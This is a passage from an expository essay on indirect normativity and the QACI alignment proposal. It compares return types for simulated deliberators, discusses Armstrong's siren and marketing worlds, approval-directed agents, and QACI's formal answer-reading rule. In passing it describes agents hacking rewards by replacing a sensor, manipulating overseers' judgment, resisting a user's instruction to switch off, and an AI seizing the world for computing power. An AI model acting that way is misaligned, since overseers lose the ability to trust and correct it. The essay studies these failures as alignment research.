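This also lets an agent have the preference about the button. Suppose the agent assigns probability 1/2 to never pressing the button, 1/4 to pressing it on the first day, 1/8 to pressing it on the second, and so on. At the start, its expected utility is 0. After a day without a press, the probability that it will ever press the button falls to 1/3, and its expected utility falls to about −3.3. After a second day without a press, they fall to 1/5 and −6. The agent can calculate these values without evaluating the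 all-zero string, and it has good reason to press the button immediately.

A critical review of Demski's essay described a case where the method fails. Suppose someone picks a program at random at the beginning of time, and a machine presses the button on day n if the program halts after n steps. An agent can calculate the probability that the machine presses the button within the first n days. But the probability that the machine ever presses it is the probability that a random program halts, which no algorithm can compute, so the agent can't compute its expected utility. The reviewer also doubted that anyone needs uncomputable preferences.

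Demski later wrote that he had set up a false dichotomy for illustration. His preferred approach relied on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. It lets an agent revise its expectations however it likes, as long as nobody can easily exploit them with a series of bets. He acknowledged that if delay brought real benefit, such an agent might put off pressing the button forever while still believing it would press it one day.

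Another drawback of returning a function over events is that it mixes the deliberators' beliefs with their preferences. Building the well has a utility of 0.8 only because they believe the probability of clean groundwater is 0.8, and the survey could make that figure out of date. They could instead assign values only to events that settle everything they care about, and leave the averaging to the agent. If they care only about safe water, they need to return just two values.

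### Worlds without a "me"

Suppose a world contains two identical villages, one in the east and one in the west, each with a resident called Ana. The Anas are exactly alike, and each wants safe water for herself. Either could read a complete description of the world and still not know which Ana she was.

The deliberators would need centred worlds to state what each Ana wants. A centred world is a world plus a position in it, usually that of a particular person at a particular time. If only the eastern village gets safe water, the world is worth 1 when centred on the eastern Ana and 0 when centred on the western Ana. A function over ordinary worlds has to give this world a single value, so it can't express the preference that both women would state in the same words.

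In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai (2011) listed three ways to design a selfish agent. The agent's utility function could depend only on its own perceptions. The function could instead be a fixed one over worlds, containing a description of the agent detailed enough to pick it out. Or the agent could start by caring about everyone and, with each observation, stop caring about anyone who hadn't made the same observation.

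An agent that cares only about its own perceptions may want to change its design. In an example from the discussion of Dai's post, an egoist is about to be copied. One copy will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist wants that copy to choose the two units, since both copies will be its future selves. But if the copy is also an egoist, it will take the one unit. The agent with a fixed description avoids this conflict, but Dai pointed out that people aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains.

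One commenter replied that a person can point to himself without a description, and compared this to a file offset, a number in a computer's memory that gives the location of some data. The number still works if someone moves the whole computer, but on another computer it refers to different data.

The comparison suggests that a simulation may go wrong because the simulated person's "me" refers to someone in the simulation, whereas the recorded person's "me" referred to someone in the real world. In the 2012 discussion of Christiano's proposal, Dai warned that if egoism is the right morality, or if our actual values are largely selfish, the simulated people might realise this and get the AI to value them instead of us. He thought indirect normativity in general would have difficulty capturing selfish values with the correct references.

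Asking for a function over ordinary worlds wouldn't prevent this. The deliberators couldn't write "me", but they could still describe themselves and give high values to worlds full of computers running happy copies of them. They could equally well describe the living people and favour them. The designers could instead use centred worlds and have the reading rule put the centre at the agent's location, so that the deliberators could refer to the people around the agent. This would pick out the right village even if the universe contained many identical ones. But copies of the agent in different villages would then have different goals, and before being copied, the agent would have the egoist's reason to change its design.

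*Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) proposes a way to express self-interest without a "me". An agent adds up the wellbeing (w) of all entities, weighting each by its connectedness (c) to the agent's own pattern of information, so the total is Σ c · w. The deliberators could use such a sum in a function over ordinary worlds, but they would have to choose whose pattern to measure from, and at what time. If they used the person's pattern at the time of the recording, the living original might well be closer to it than a deliberator who had spent centuries in reflection. If they used their own patterns at the end of the deliberation, the weights would favour the simulated people.

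The deliberators might also give up their selfishness. Dai pointed out that a person could come to see the narrowing of his concern as a mistake and return to the values he had before his first observation, which weren't selfish. But he might equally decide to keep his current values, and Dai didn't know which was right.

Dai (2023) still counted this as an open problem in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. Updateless decision theory avoids it by using a kind of utility function that cannot express indexical values, which depend on who or where one is, but people seem to have such values. One commenter argued that committing in advance to care about one's copies is always sensible, and that not doing so is a failure of rationality, like the conflicts people have with their future selves over when to enjoy something. Dai continued to regard most of the problems on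 his list as wide open.

### Siren worlds

The deliberators could write a rule for scoring worlds and return it without looking at any particular world. Alternatively, the goal definition could show them each possible world in full and use their verdict as U(w). They could then notice things that a rule would miss, but the simulation would have an input from outside, which it doesn't need when the deliberators return a single number. The agent may be able to build a world that would mislead them.

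Armstrong (2014), in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, explained how this could go wrong. He imagined an evil superintelligence that can only design future worlds and show them to people, who decide whether to make them real. It would try to design a siren world, which seems irresistibly attractive but conceals terrible suffering. In his example, the world looks strange but intriguing at first. As the inspector looks deeper, he seems to learn more about what goodness means, and whenever he has a doubt, he finds new confirmation that the world is good. The suffering is hidden at a level of complexity that no human mind could reach.

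If a siren world is possible, a search through all possible worlds will find it, even if no evil designer created it. Armstrong said that Christiano's indirect normativity had inspired the idea of siren worlds.

Genuinely good worlds might well outnumber siren worlds, since a siren world needs both the suffering and the means of hiding it. But an agent that maximises U picks the world with the highest score, and Armstrong thought that even without hidden evil, this would probably be what he called a marketing world, where everything serves to impress the inspector. A world of happy people would probably score lower, because they don't spend their lives proving to a hypothetical observer that they are happy. Similarly, if the inspectors test the village's water at only one pump, the world with the best test result may be one in which the agent has spent the whole budget on that pump.

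Armstrong's remedy was to search less thoroughly. Suppose one world in a million is acceptable, and one in a trillion is a siren or marketing world. A random sample of ten million worlds will contain about ten acceptable ones and has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing a siren or marketing world. A search through ten trillion worlds will find about ten siren or marketing worlds, and one of them will score highest. Armstrong also considered choosing at random among all the worlds people would find acceptable. Another of his suggestions was to compare only the 2^25, or about 34 million, worlds that could result from 25 yes-or-no decisions about humanity's future. This works only if none of the decisions leads to an AI that is itself trying to impress the inspectors.

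That condition may be hard to meet. One commenter imagined a decision about whether to invest in a small company that will later build an AI devoted to making paperclips. The AI will exist only if the inspectors choose its world, so it has a reason to make that world appealing. It might even cover the world with billboards arguing for its own creation, and an inspector who read one might build the AI, whatever the original decision was about. Another commenter pointed out that worlds run by a slightly botched friendly AI could look as attractive as siren worlds and be far more common, in which case random sampling would offer little protection.

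Other participants doubted that marketing worlds would be bad. One argued that the things people value tend to come together. A car designed to be fast, efficient and durable will be aerodynamic even if nobody asks for that, and a society with good education and fairly distributed wealth would probably have little crime. Armstrong replied that the more control an AI has over how people look and behave, the better it can make their world appear, so it would replace real liberty with the appearance of liberty whenever that looked better. His reply seems right as far as appearances go, because people can look free to an inspector without being free, whereas a car can't be fast without a suitable shape.

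It is also unclear why the highest-scoring world should be worse than a random acceptable one. If the deliberators' judgment is the best available guide to value, their favourite world seems the best choice, even if it is unlikely to be the best world. Armstrong answered that resources are finite, so any used to make a good impression are unavailable for anything else. This gives some reason to expect a marketing world to be disappointing, but it doesn't show that it would be terrible.

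A more practical objection was that siren worlds couldn't seduce anyone because nobody can look at whole universes. But the agent only has to predict that the deliberators would approve of a certain kind of world, and then be able to create it. A very powerful agent might be able to do both, though a weak one could do neither.

One commenter wrote that he had never thought a person's opinion of a world, seen through some fixed window, was a viable form of indirect normativity. Deliberators who return a rule in advance avoid the worst of the danger, because no world can change their minds. Their rule may still contain errors, and Armstrong warned that a thorough search will find any worlds that score highly because of them. The deliberators could spend centuries looking for such errors, but if they did so by examining the worlds their rule scored highest, they would expose themselves to siren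 worlds.

Years later, a commenter asked Armstrong whether the real lesson was to avoid naive optimisation and model one's uncertainty about preferences carefully. He largely agreed, but thought that some pressure against optimising might still be useful. Careful modelling by the agent wouldn't help if its goal were defined by using the deliberators' verdict as U(w). Even if the agent knew that a siren world would fool them, their mistaken approval would still be the utility it was supposed to maximise. The deliberators would have to build caution into the function, perhaps by giving the same top value to every world they considered very good. The agent would then gain nothing by making such a world more impressive, but it would still have no reason to prefer a genuinely good world to a siren world that also received the top value.

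## Returning a score for each action or policy

An agent that has a function over worlds still needs probabilities for those worlds and a rule for how its own choice affects them. In his post on Arbital, Christiano suggested having the deliberators judge actions instead. He wrote U′(a) for how good he would judge the action a to be after an idealised process of reflection. The agent takes the action that makes

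E[U′(a)]

as large as possible, where the expectation covers the agent's uncertainty about what the judgment would be.

In the village, scores of 0.8 for the well and 0.6 for the bottles already account for arsenic in the groundwater and for bottles that go missing. The agent only has to estimate the scores and take the action with the higher score.

### Leaving beliefs and decision theory to the deliberators

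In the earlier example where a decision to drill was evidence of clean groundwater, the agent's choice depended on whether it counted that evidence. If the deliberators return U, the designers have to decide in advance whether it should, whereas deliberators who return U′ can spend a century on the question and include their conclusion in the scores.

The agent can act before it knows what they would conclude. Suppose it gives probability 0.7 to their counting only what actions cause and scoring the well 0.8, and probability 0.3 to their also counting the evidence that actions provide and scoring the well 0.95. The well's expected score is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.845. The bottles score 0.9 either way, so the agent ships them.

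Christiano admitted that this feels like a bit of a cheat. To guess the scores, the agent still has to work out which actions lead to good results, as it would under any definition. But the designers avoid committing to a particular account of expected utility that might be mistaken. He also thought U′ was no harder to define than U and just as easy for a program to estimate. It might even be easier to define, because worlds are so large and complex that people might have to become very different before they could evaluate them, whereas actions are "close to home".

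Christiano called an agent of this kind approval-directed. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes an agent that estimates how its overseer would rate each action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, he compared such agents with agents that pursue a utility function, and listed other questions the designers could leave open, such as how to treat infinities and very small probabilities. The designers would also not have to commit to a prior. An agent that maximises expected utility under a built-in prior has a reason to give its successors the same prior, but an approval-directed agent would give them whichever prior it expected the overseer to favour.

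Action scores also remove a difficulty with the single number. An agent trying to raise the number could believe that the number would be 0.1 if it built the well, and this belief could be true merely because the agent never built the well. A list of scores has an entry for the well whatever the agent does. If the entry is 0.8, an agent that expects 0.1 is wrong, and a better understanding of the deliberators would correct it. An agent that follows Christiano's formula literally also has no reason to use the threat about the bottles, because it compares the entries in a list that it treats as fixed. The deliberators might still let what they know about the agent affect the list, but the agent wouldn't be choosing its behaviour to influence them.

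Christiano thought approval-direction would make it easier to get an agent to respect its own limits. In one example, which he took from Yudkowsky, an AI considers dismantling its user's brain to learn everything in it. Predicting that the user would disapprove doesn't require a sophisticated theory of caution. In another, a user tells an agent to switch off, but the agent believes it could do more good by continuing to run. It switches off if the user gives that action the higher score. Christiano acknowledged that this leaves the overseer to work out how much a fallible reasoner should trust itself.

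### What the deliberators have to know

To score an action, the deliberators need to foresee its consequences. If they returned a function over worlds instead, they could leave that prediction to the agent. Christiano raised this as a possible problem but didn't think it was serious. He wrote that U′ "just needs to be as wise as the AI itself". If an action is good because of a consequence the agent can't anticipate, the deliberators' foresight won't help the agent choose it. He also thought people would have to be much wiser to deserve control of the entire future than to predict the results of actions today.

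To be "as wise" as the agent, the deliberators must have the agent's evidence. Suppose the deliberators in the village example remember enough about the valley to give clean groundwater a probability of 0.5, so they return 0.5 for the well and 0.6 for the bottles. The agent has a recent survey that raises the probability to 0.8. It predicts both scores correctly and ships the bottles, although it knows that the well is more likely to provide safe water. The deliberators may be far wiser than the agent in other ways, with centuries to think and unlimited computers, but they don't have the survey. If the goal definition includes the survey in their input, they return 0.8 for the well and the agent builds it.

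A short calculation gives the general condition. Let I be the agent's information, J the deliberators' information, and u(a) the value of what would actually happen if the agent did a. Deliberators who score actions by expected value return U′(a) = E[u(a) | J]. If J includes everything in I, and both sides start from the same prior, then

E[U′(a) | I] = E[ E[u(a) | J] | I ] = E[u(a) | I].

An agent that maximises the expected score will then choose as well as one that maximises the expected value directly. When the agent has the survey and the deliberators don't, J no longer includes everything in I, and the equation can fail.

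According to the equation, deliberators who know more than the agent do no harm. If they know for certain whether the groundwater is clean, they will give the well a score of 1 or 0. An agent with the survey thinks a score of 1 has probability 0.8, so its expected score for the well is still 0.8. Christiano made the same point with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. People might find out which one if they reflected for long enough, but to guide the AI's choice, they only need to use at least as much evidence as the AI and think for at least as long. He concluded that the person scoring an action needs to know everything the AI knows, "and nothing more".

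An overseer's extra knowledge can do harm if the scores don't reflect how much is at stake. Christiano imagined an agent deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. The agent believes that its overseer knows whether the bridge will hold and gives the best action a score of 1 and every other action 0. It drives across because that is probably the best action, even though not crossing might be only slightly worse if the bridge holds, and a collapse would be a disaster.

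The same can happen in the village. Suppose the groundwater is clean with probability 0.6. A clean well is worth 1, a poisoned well is worth 0, and the bottles are certain to arrive and are worth 0.9. Deliberators who know the state of the groundwater and mark only the best action will give a 1 to the well if the groundwater is clean and to the bottles if it isn't. The agent's expected scores are then 0.6 for the well and 0.4 for the bottles, so it drills. If the deliberators returned the values themselves, the expected scores would be 0.6 and 0.9, and the agent would ship the bottles.

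It is hard to ensure the deliberators have everything the agent has. Arbital's *Informed oversight* warns that an agent may have difficulty overseeing even a less intelligent one. The overseer's score has to be an efficient estimate relative to the other agent, meaning the other agent can't predict any error in it. In the village, the agent with the survey can predict that a score of 0.5 for the well is too low.

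*Informed oversight* discusses one remedy, letting the overseer see the agent's thoughts as well as its action, but the overseer would then have to understand how the agent's mind works. Deliberators with unlimited computing power and the agent's code could rerun the agent to find out what it had concluded. That would give them the agent's knowledge but also expose them to the influence that Nesov wanted to keep out.

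Some of the agent's knowledge may come from its own reasoning, in terms the deliberators have never seen. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) gives the example of an AI that is inventing nanotechnology and considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". A human supervisor who doesn't know what the phrase means can't say whether the plan is good. The essay is about an imitation of a present-day supervisor inside the AI's planning process. Christiano's deliberators would have centuries to learn the physics, but they would still need enough information to work out what the phrase referred to. A commenter on the essay suggested rewarding the AI for explanations that the simulated human understands well enough to rerun the experiments.

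### What a string of bits does

"Build the well" is a description in words, but a computer outputs bits, and their effect depends on the equipment that receives them. In their mathematical account of QACI, Leake and Persson define the AI's possible actions as a finite set of bit strings. In *an evangelion dialogue explaining the qaci alignment plan*, Leake suggests deciding in advance what will happen to the chosen string. For example, a computer could run it as a Linux command.

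Suppose the agent sends 01 to order the drilling and 10 to order the bottles. Deliberators who don't know the code can only give both strings the same score. If each meaning seems equally likely, that score is (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.7, and the agent has no reason to prefer either string. If they have the code backwards, they give 01 a score of 0.6 and 10 a score of 0.8, and the agent orders the bottles. The agent may know what both strings do, but its goal is to send the string with the higher score. If its goal were a function over worlds, the agent could use this knowledge, because it would predict the effects of each string with its own model.

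The deliberators therefore need a description of the agent's actuators, the devices through which it acts. For a Linux command, they would need to know which computer will run it, what software is installed, and what the computer can reach over its network. Leake and Persson plan to supply large files of "observations", which would probably include the AI's code, a full explanation of the plan, and a copy of Wikipedia. If the code for the two orders were in those files, the deliberators' formula could look it up. The formula could also look up the survey, provided the survey exists before the designers complete the files.

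For these reasons, actions seem less familiar to people than Christiano suggested. A person can judge a proposal to dig a well without first changing into a different person, but an action can also be a string that contains the program of a new AI, and its consequences may include most of the future. The deliberators don't need to foresee more of that future than the agent can, but a very capable agent may foresee a great deal.

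### Planning inside the agent

There are 2^1000, or about 10^301, strings of 1,000 bits. No real agent can estimate a score for each one, so it needs a way to find promising ones. A natural method is to start from a desired result, such as safe water in the village, and work backwards to a command that might produce it. An agent whose official goal concerns only actions may then have goals about outcomes within its planning process.

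Christiano took this doubt more seriously in his Arbital post. A superintelligent AI probably won't calculate the value of each action and take the best one. It may have to think about how to think, and maximising expected utility might be a useful principle for organising all its parts. If so, it isn't clear that maximising E[U′(a)] could serve the same purpose. Christiano considered this the best reason to study decision theory, though he thought the case was weaker than people often assumed.

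Christiano later considered two ways for the agent to make its internal decisions. It could choose them for their effect on the score of its final action, or each decision could have its own scoring function, so that "search the drilling records next" would receive a score just as "build the well" does. He preferred separate scores where feasible, but he didn't see a serious danger in the first method. If the planning process had a poor internal goal and proposed something terrible, the proposal would receive a low score and the agent wouldn't carry it out.

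His reply works better for safety than for competence. Suppose the planner looks only for ways to deliver as many litres as possible. Scoring can reject a plan to pump contaminated water, but it can't choose a modest, clean well that the planner never proposed. The reply also assumes that planning does no damage before the agent acts. Christiano imagined a possible exception, in which someone extorts the part of the AI that manages its memory by running copies of that part in settings that reward forgetting, hoping the original will forget a critical fact. He didn't take this very seriously, but *In defense of maximization* still says the biggest question is whether approval-direction is a plausible way to organise an AI's internal behaviour. He would also have been more comfortable with systems that didn't use their ingenuity to look for ways to exploit their users.

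### Why QACI uses action scores

Leake and Persson wrote that QACI could return a proper utility function, but they didn't see how this would help. They thought it would only constrain what the AI could do, without making the answer easier for the AI to guess. One possible advantage they mentioned was that a utility function might let the AI give less weight to cases where it is inside a hostile simulation, because it has little influence over the future there. They weren't sure this would work, so they kept the simpler return type.

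Another reason, given in Leake's dialogue, is that an AI that only looks for the highest-scoring string doesn't have to care about the world around it, or even know that its mathematical problem refers to that world. As in Christiano's construction, the scoring program takes no input, so the AI can't tamper with the true scores.

The AI's indifference to the world is also dangerous. One character says that such an AI would, if it could, take over the world and kill everyone to get more computing power. It might also accidentally destroy itself in the process, because it doesn't properly understand that it is part of the world. The dialogue therefore requires strong containment, so that the AI can predictably affect the world only through the action it returns. The designers would have to achieve this containment separately, which would be hard, because U′ does not provide it.

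Leake defended the return type more broadly in an online exchange about QACI, arguing that a function that scores actions can fully express which ones are preferable to others. Deliberators who decide that maximising a utility over worlds is a mistake can give a high score to another kind of action, such as building an assistant that accepts correction and helps people find a better scheme. This argument supports using scores to express preferences among actions, but the deliberators can use such scores only if they know what the actions do.

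### How one action can be enough

The AI in QACI returns one action and stops. As *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* explains, a single decision is enough if it can be "run me again" with different inputs. The AI could therefore still suit a village whose groundwater it should test before it decides.

In the village, the AI's action could be a program that tests the groundwater and runs the AI again with the result. The second run builds the well if the groundwater is clean and ships the bottles if it isn't. The deliberators should give this action 0.92, the same value the plan had when they returned a single number. They also need to receive the test result in the second run. Otherwise they will return 0.8 for the well and 0.6 for the bottles again, and the AI will drill even if it has found arsenic.

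*one shot ai delegating embedded agency and decision theory* compares a "one-shot AI", which acts once, with a continuous AI, which keeps observing and acting. The one-shot AI can match anything the continuous one does by returning the code for a continuous AI. To choose good code, it has to account for the new program running inside the world, subject to its physical laws. The designers can therefore delegate the problem of embedded agency, which is how an agent should reason about a world that contains it. The essay is more tentative about whether they can delegate decision theory in the same way. With QACI, the simulated user would only have to decide that the AI should choose actions under the user's preferred decision theory.

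This makes the first action very hard to choose. A commenter on Leake's dialogue objected that the AI would probably have to be strongly superintelligent before the scheme worked at all. The commenter wanted a system that starts working gradually, so that people could raise its capabilities just far enough. The deliberators' job is also harder, because they have to predict how the new AI will behave to score its code. When the action is "run me again", they have to predict how the original agent will behave.

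### Comparing two actions at a time

The deliberators may not know whether a well deserves 0.8 or 0.7, even if they are sure that it is better than the bottles. The rough sketch of QACI suggests showing the simulated user a pair of actions and asking which is preferable, and doing this for every possible pair in both orders. A user who always picks the first option will choose the well from (well, bottles) and the bottles from (bottles, well), so the two answers cancel out. If the user picks the well both times, that is evidence that the well is preferable. According to the sketch, this should remove some of the noise from cases where the mathematics has picked out something other than the intended user.

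However, a comparison leaves out how much better one action is. In the example with a clean well worth 1 and bottles worth 0.9, deliberators who know the state of the groundwater prefer the well with probability 0.6. An agent that follows the more probable preference will drill and risk poisoning people for a gain of 0.1. Deliberators with exactly the agent's information would choose the bottles, because their expected value is 0.9 and the well's is 0.6. So deliberators who return comparisons must know what the agent knows "and nothing more", as Christiano specifies, while deliberators who return expected values can safely know more.

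The comparisons may also fail to produce a best action. Suppose the agent could build rain tanks as well, and considers three rankings equally likely:

- well, bottles, tanks
- bottles, tanks, well
- tanks, well, bottles

The well then beats the bottles, the bottles beat the tanks, and the tanks beat the well, each with probability 2/3. Counting victories leaves a three-way tie. The designers would need a rule for such cases, and they would have to choose it before the deliberators could advise them.

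### Policies and histories

The deliberators could score policies instead of single actions. A policy specifies an action for every observation. With one test and two possible responses to each result, the village has four policies.

| If the groundwater is clean | If it contains arsenic | Probability of safe water |
|---|---|---|
| Build the well | Build the well | 0.8 |
| Ship the bottles | Ship the bottles | 0.6 |
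| Build the well | Ship the bottles | 0.92 |
| Ship the bottles | Build the well | 0.48 |

Deliberators who score policies need to know what tests the agent can run and what the results would mean, but they don't need the actual result, because the best policy already covers both possibilities.

The deliberators could instead return a reward function that gives a number to each history, which is a record of what the agent has observed and done. Suppose they reward every history in which a sensor reports safe water. The agent would then use its own model of the world to find a policy likely to lead to such histories, and it might discover that replacing the sensor is easier than drilling. Deliberators who scored the policy "replace the sensor" directly would give it 0 if they understood what it did.

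The online exchange about QACI began with a participant's summary, in which the simulated person is asked for the best reward function over histories and a learning algorithm then trains a policy to maximise it. He added that he didn't know where the necessary model of the world would come from. Leake replied that the question should be about the best utility function over policies, and that an ideal reasoner should then guess which action maximises it. Leake kept the participant's notation, which still described a function of histories, but the participant replaced it in his next version with a function from policies to numbers.

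Leake also explained why the AI needs a whole function and shouldn't just use its single best guess about the simulated person. Suppose the AI considers three hypotheses about the person's answer. Under the most probable one, at 0.4, the well scores 1 and the bottles score 0.9. Under the other two, at 0.3 each, the well scores 0 and the bottles score 0.9 and 0.8 respectively. An AI that first picks the most probable hypothesis will build the well. An AI that keeps all three expects 0.4 for the well and 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.87 for the bottles, so it ships the bottles. Leake wanted the AI to average across the hypotheses like this before choosing.

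The participant then asked why the simulated person should have to write a function. The person could instead rate a single policy, or rate a particular action given the agent's current situation. This would be easier for the person, but the policy or action would enter the simulation as an input, and a long string of bits can contain an argument, a false proof or a disguised threat. Christiano had a similar worry that an AI optimising for a real overseer's approval may find actions that distort the overseer's judgment as soon as the overseer sees them. Such an action would be a small version of Armstrong's siren world, and returning a rule in advance gives the same partial protection against it.

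Action scores have a counterpart in current machine learning. In an interview on AXRP (2025), a podcast about AI safety, David Lindner discussed a training method that rewards an AI at each step for the action's immediate results and for how sensible people judge the action to be in the long term. The immediate results of an intermediate step often bring no reward, so most of its reward comes from the human judgment. Testing the groundwater is such a step, since the test supplies no water. Deliberators who scored it by its immediate result would give it 0. To give it 0.92, they have to believe that the agent will respond sensibly to what it finds.

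Scoring policies can also lead to a different choice than scoring each action in the situation where the agent takes it. Suppose a bandit can predict the agent's policy and will seize the water truck if and only if he expects the agent to pay a ransom. If the policy is to refuse, he leaves the truck alone and the bottles reach the village with probability 0.6. If the policy is to pay, he seizes the truck and they arrive with probability 0.3. Deliberators who compare the policies will prefer refusing. But if they score only the actions available once the bandit has the truck, they will give paying 0.3 and refusing 0. The agent will then pay, and the bandit, predicting this, will seize the truck.

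Scores for actions can still make the agent refuse if the deliberators score refusing higher in that situation, even though refusing no longer helps the village. They would do so if they had concluded that an agent should follow the policy that was best from the start. With policy scores, the designers settle that question when they choose the return type, because the agent commits to a whole plan before it observes anything.

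## From the returned text to a goal: how QACI reads an answer

The simulation outputs a string of symbols, whether the deliberators settle on a number, a function over worlds or a score for each action. QACI requires this string to be written in mathematics. If the agent read it as English, the goal would depend on what the agent took "safe water" to mean. *shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, a 2023 survey of research projects, quotes the reason for the requirement: an AI would have to interpret human concepts in its own ontology, and ontologies "break and reshape" as the AI learns.

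QACI is half of a plan by Orthogonal, a research organisation that Leake founded. It supplies a formal goal, and the other half is an AI that takes this goal as input and returns actions that pursue it. QACI has the most fully formalised reading rule of any scheme of this kind.

### A file on the user's computer

Before anyone launches the AI, a computer generates a large random file, called the question, and the user opens it. The real file is gibberish, but QACI defines the goal by what the user would have written if it had contained a request such as "return a good scoring of actions", padded with zeros to the same length.

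Leake suggests giving the user about a week, far less than the centuries in Christiano's construction. But the user can return a formula in which the same person gets a new question at the start of the same week. That version of the user reads the previous one's notes and continues the work. Leake imagines large networks of these calls, with several versions of the user working on each problem, so that the work continues even if a truck hits one of them.

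For this to be a mathematical goal, the definition has to pick out the file, the user and the answer without using any of those words.

### Finding the question and the answer

The definition starts from hypotheses about physics. A hypothesis α specifies how a universe begins and how each of its states leads to later ones. Leake and Persson give each hypothesis a mass, a number between 0 and 1 that works like a probability, except that masses may add up to less than 1.

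A program f is meant to split a state of the universe into the contents of the file and everything else. A second program g rebuilds a state from everything else and any file of the same length. If the pair works for every such file, it yields a location, a function γ from file contents to states of the universe. If q is the random question and q′ is the readable request, then γ(q) is the world as it was, and γ(q′) is the same world with q′ in place of q.

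Many pairs of programs would pass this test, perhaps including some that also alter the user's memories when they swap the file. The definition therefore gives more weight to pairs that are simple and quick to run, and whose altered worlds share more of their past with the original.

The search also has to find our world rather than another universe that happens to contain the same file. Two large files of observations help with this, one from before the question and one from after it but before the AI's launch. The definition requires all three files to be in one universe, with the later observations in the question's future. The user the search finds should then be someone who answered before the AI existed.

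The answer is harder to find because nobody knows in advance what it will be, and a short text could turn up almost anywhere. The user therefore has to sign it. For an answer π to a question q′, the signed answer is

Sign(π, q′) = Hash(π ∥ q′) ∥ π,

where ∥ joins two strings. The hash is 2^31 bits long, about 270 megabytes, and depends on both the answer and the question. A string like that is very unlikely to occur by chance. Computing it must also take longer than f and g can afford to run, because otherwise f could manufacture a signed answer instead of finding one. The AI mustn't be able to compute the hash either, though the user must. Leake and Persson suggest a hash that requires a quantum computer, with the AI confined to classical ones.

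The mass of an answer π is then

QACI(α, γ_q, ξ, q′)(π) = Σ Loc(α, future of γ_q(q′), Sign(π, q′), ξ)(γ_r),

where Loc is the search for a file, γ_q is the question's location, and the sum runs over possible locations γ_r of the signed answer. The remaining input, ξ, is information that the searches share, such as how to read a particular laptop's memory from the state of the universe. Several texts can have mass, because the week could go in more than one way and different searches can find different files.

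### From text to scores

A fixed function called EvalMath reads each text as mathematics in a formal language. If the text evaluates to an object of the required type, EvalMath returns a set containing just that object. Otherwise it returns the empty set. When the required type is a natural number, "1+2" gives {3} and "hello" gives the empty set.

In QACI the required type is a function f that outputs a scoring function u: A → [0, 1], which gives every action in the set A a number from 0 to 1. The inputs of f are the question q, the two observations μ₁ and μ₂, and the α, γ_q and ξ of the hypothesis under consideration. The user couldn't have known these things when writing the answer, but the formula can use α to examine the hypothesised universe and γ_q to put more questions to the user.

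Leake rejected having each answer search for the question from scratch, because errors would build up. If each search had a 0.9 chance of finding the right user, the chance of ten searches in a row all succeeding would be about 0.35.

The mass of a scoring function u is the total mass of the texts that produce it:

QACI₀(α, γ_q, ξ)(u) = Σ QACI(α, γ_q, ξ, q′₀)(π),

where q′₀ is the initial request and the sum runs over the texts π for which EvalMath(π) contains an f with f(q, μ₁, μ₂, α, γ_q, ξ) = u. Two texts with different wording pool their mass if they give every action the same score.

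The last step combines the scoring functions. Let h stand for a complete hypothesis, consisting of a physics, the shared information and the locations of the three files, and let w(h) be its mass. In the simplest version,

Score(a) = Σ w(h) · N(h, u) · u(a),

where the sum runs over all hypotheses and scoring functions. N(h, u) is the mass that QACI₀ gives to u under h, divided by the total for all scoring functions under h. This division is called normalising. The AI then looks for an action with a high score.

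| Function | Takes | Gives |
|---|---|---|
| Loc | A physics, a distribution over times, a string and shared information | A mass for each location of the string |
| QACI | A physics, the question's location, shared information and a new question | A mass for each answer text |
| EvalMath | A text | A set with one mathematical object, or the empty set |
| QACI₀ | A physics, the question's location and shared information | A mass for each scoring function |
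| Compose | A mass for each scoring function | One scoring function |
| AI | One scoring function | One action |

### Three answers about the village

Suppose that under one hypothesis the search finds three texts.

| Text | Mass | Score for the well | Score for the bottles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.2 | Does not parse | Does not parse |

Text C drops out. The other two have a total mass of 0.8, so normalising gives text A a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and text B a weight of 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. The scores are

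- well: 0.625 × 0.8 + 0.375 × 0.1 = 0.5375
- bottles: 0.625 × 0.6 + 0.375 × 0.9 = 0.7125

The AI ships the bottles, even though text A has the most mass and ranks the well higher. Text B outweighs text A because its scores are much further apart.

Under a rule that used only the text with the most mass, the AI would build the well. Leake's dialogue uses such a rule when versions of the user call one another, taking the answer with the most mass among those that evaluate properly, and uses averaging only in the final step.

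Normalising can change the choice only when there are several hypotheses. Suppose another hypothesis has the same mass as this one, but its only usable text has a mass of 0.1 and scores the well 0.9 and the bottles 0.3. Without normalising, the well would get 0.43 + 0.09 = 0.52 and the bottles 0.57 + 0.03 = 0.60, so the AI would choose the bottles. With normalising, the well gets 0.5375 + 0.9 = 1.4375 and the bottles get 0.7125 + 0.3 = 1.0125, so the AI builds the well.

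Leake wanted users to be able to run long and complicated deliberations without losing influence because the result was harder to find. Normalising makes this possible, but it also increases the weight of mistakes. If the search picks out the wrong file, and one stray text with a mass of a billionth happens to evaluate, that text gets the hypothesis's entire weight.

### Answers of the wrong type

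Text C might have failed because of one missing bracket. If text A had the same error, text B would get all the weight and the bottles would win by 0.9 to 0.1, without anyone asking the author of text A what it meant.

EvalMath also returns the empty set for correct mathematics that isn't a scoring function, such as the number 0.8 or a function over worlds. Skipping these answers is safer than forcing a meaning on them, because a rule that accepted any text could turn a carefully written program into an arbitrary list of scores. The user can reduce the risk of returning an unusable answer by spending part of the week checking the text with software before signing it.

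Limiting scores to between 0 and 1 keeps a badly located answer from outweighing the rest. Suppose such an answer has a weight of one in a million and gives the bottles a score of a billion. Without the limit, it would add 1,000 to their total and outweigh every genuine answer. Capping the score at 1 reduces that contribution to one millionth.

The earlier version of QACI, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, clamps the values, replacing any value outside the permitted range with the nearest one inside. If a user writes percentages and scores the well 80 and the bottles 60, clamping turns both into 1 and loses the preference between them. The later version makes the range part of the required type, so it discards the user's whole answer and leaves the decision to everyone else.

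### Finding the wrong author

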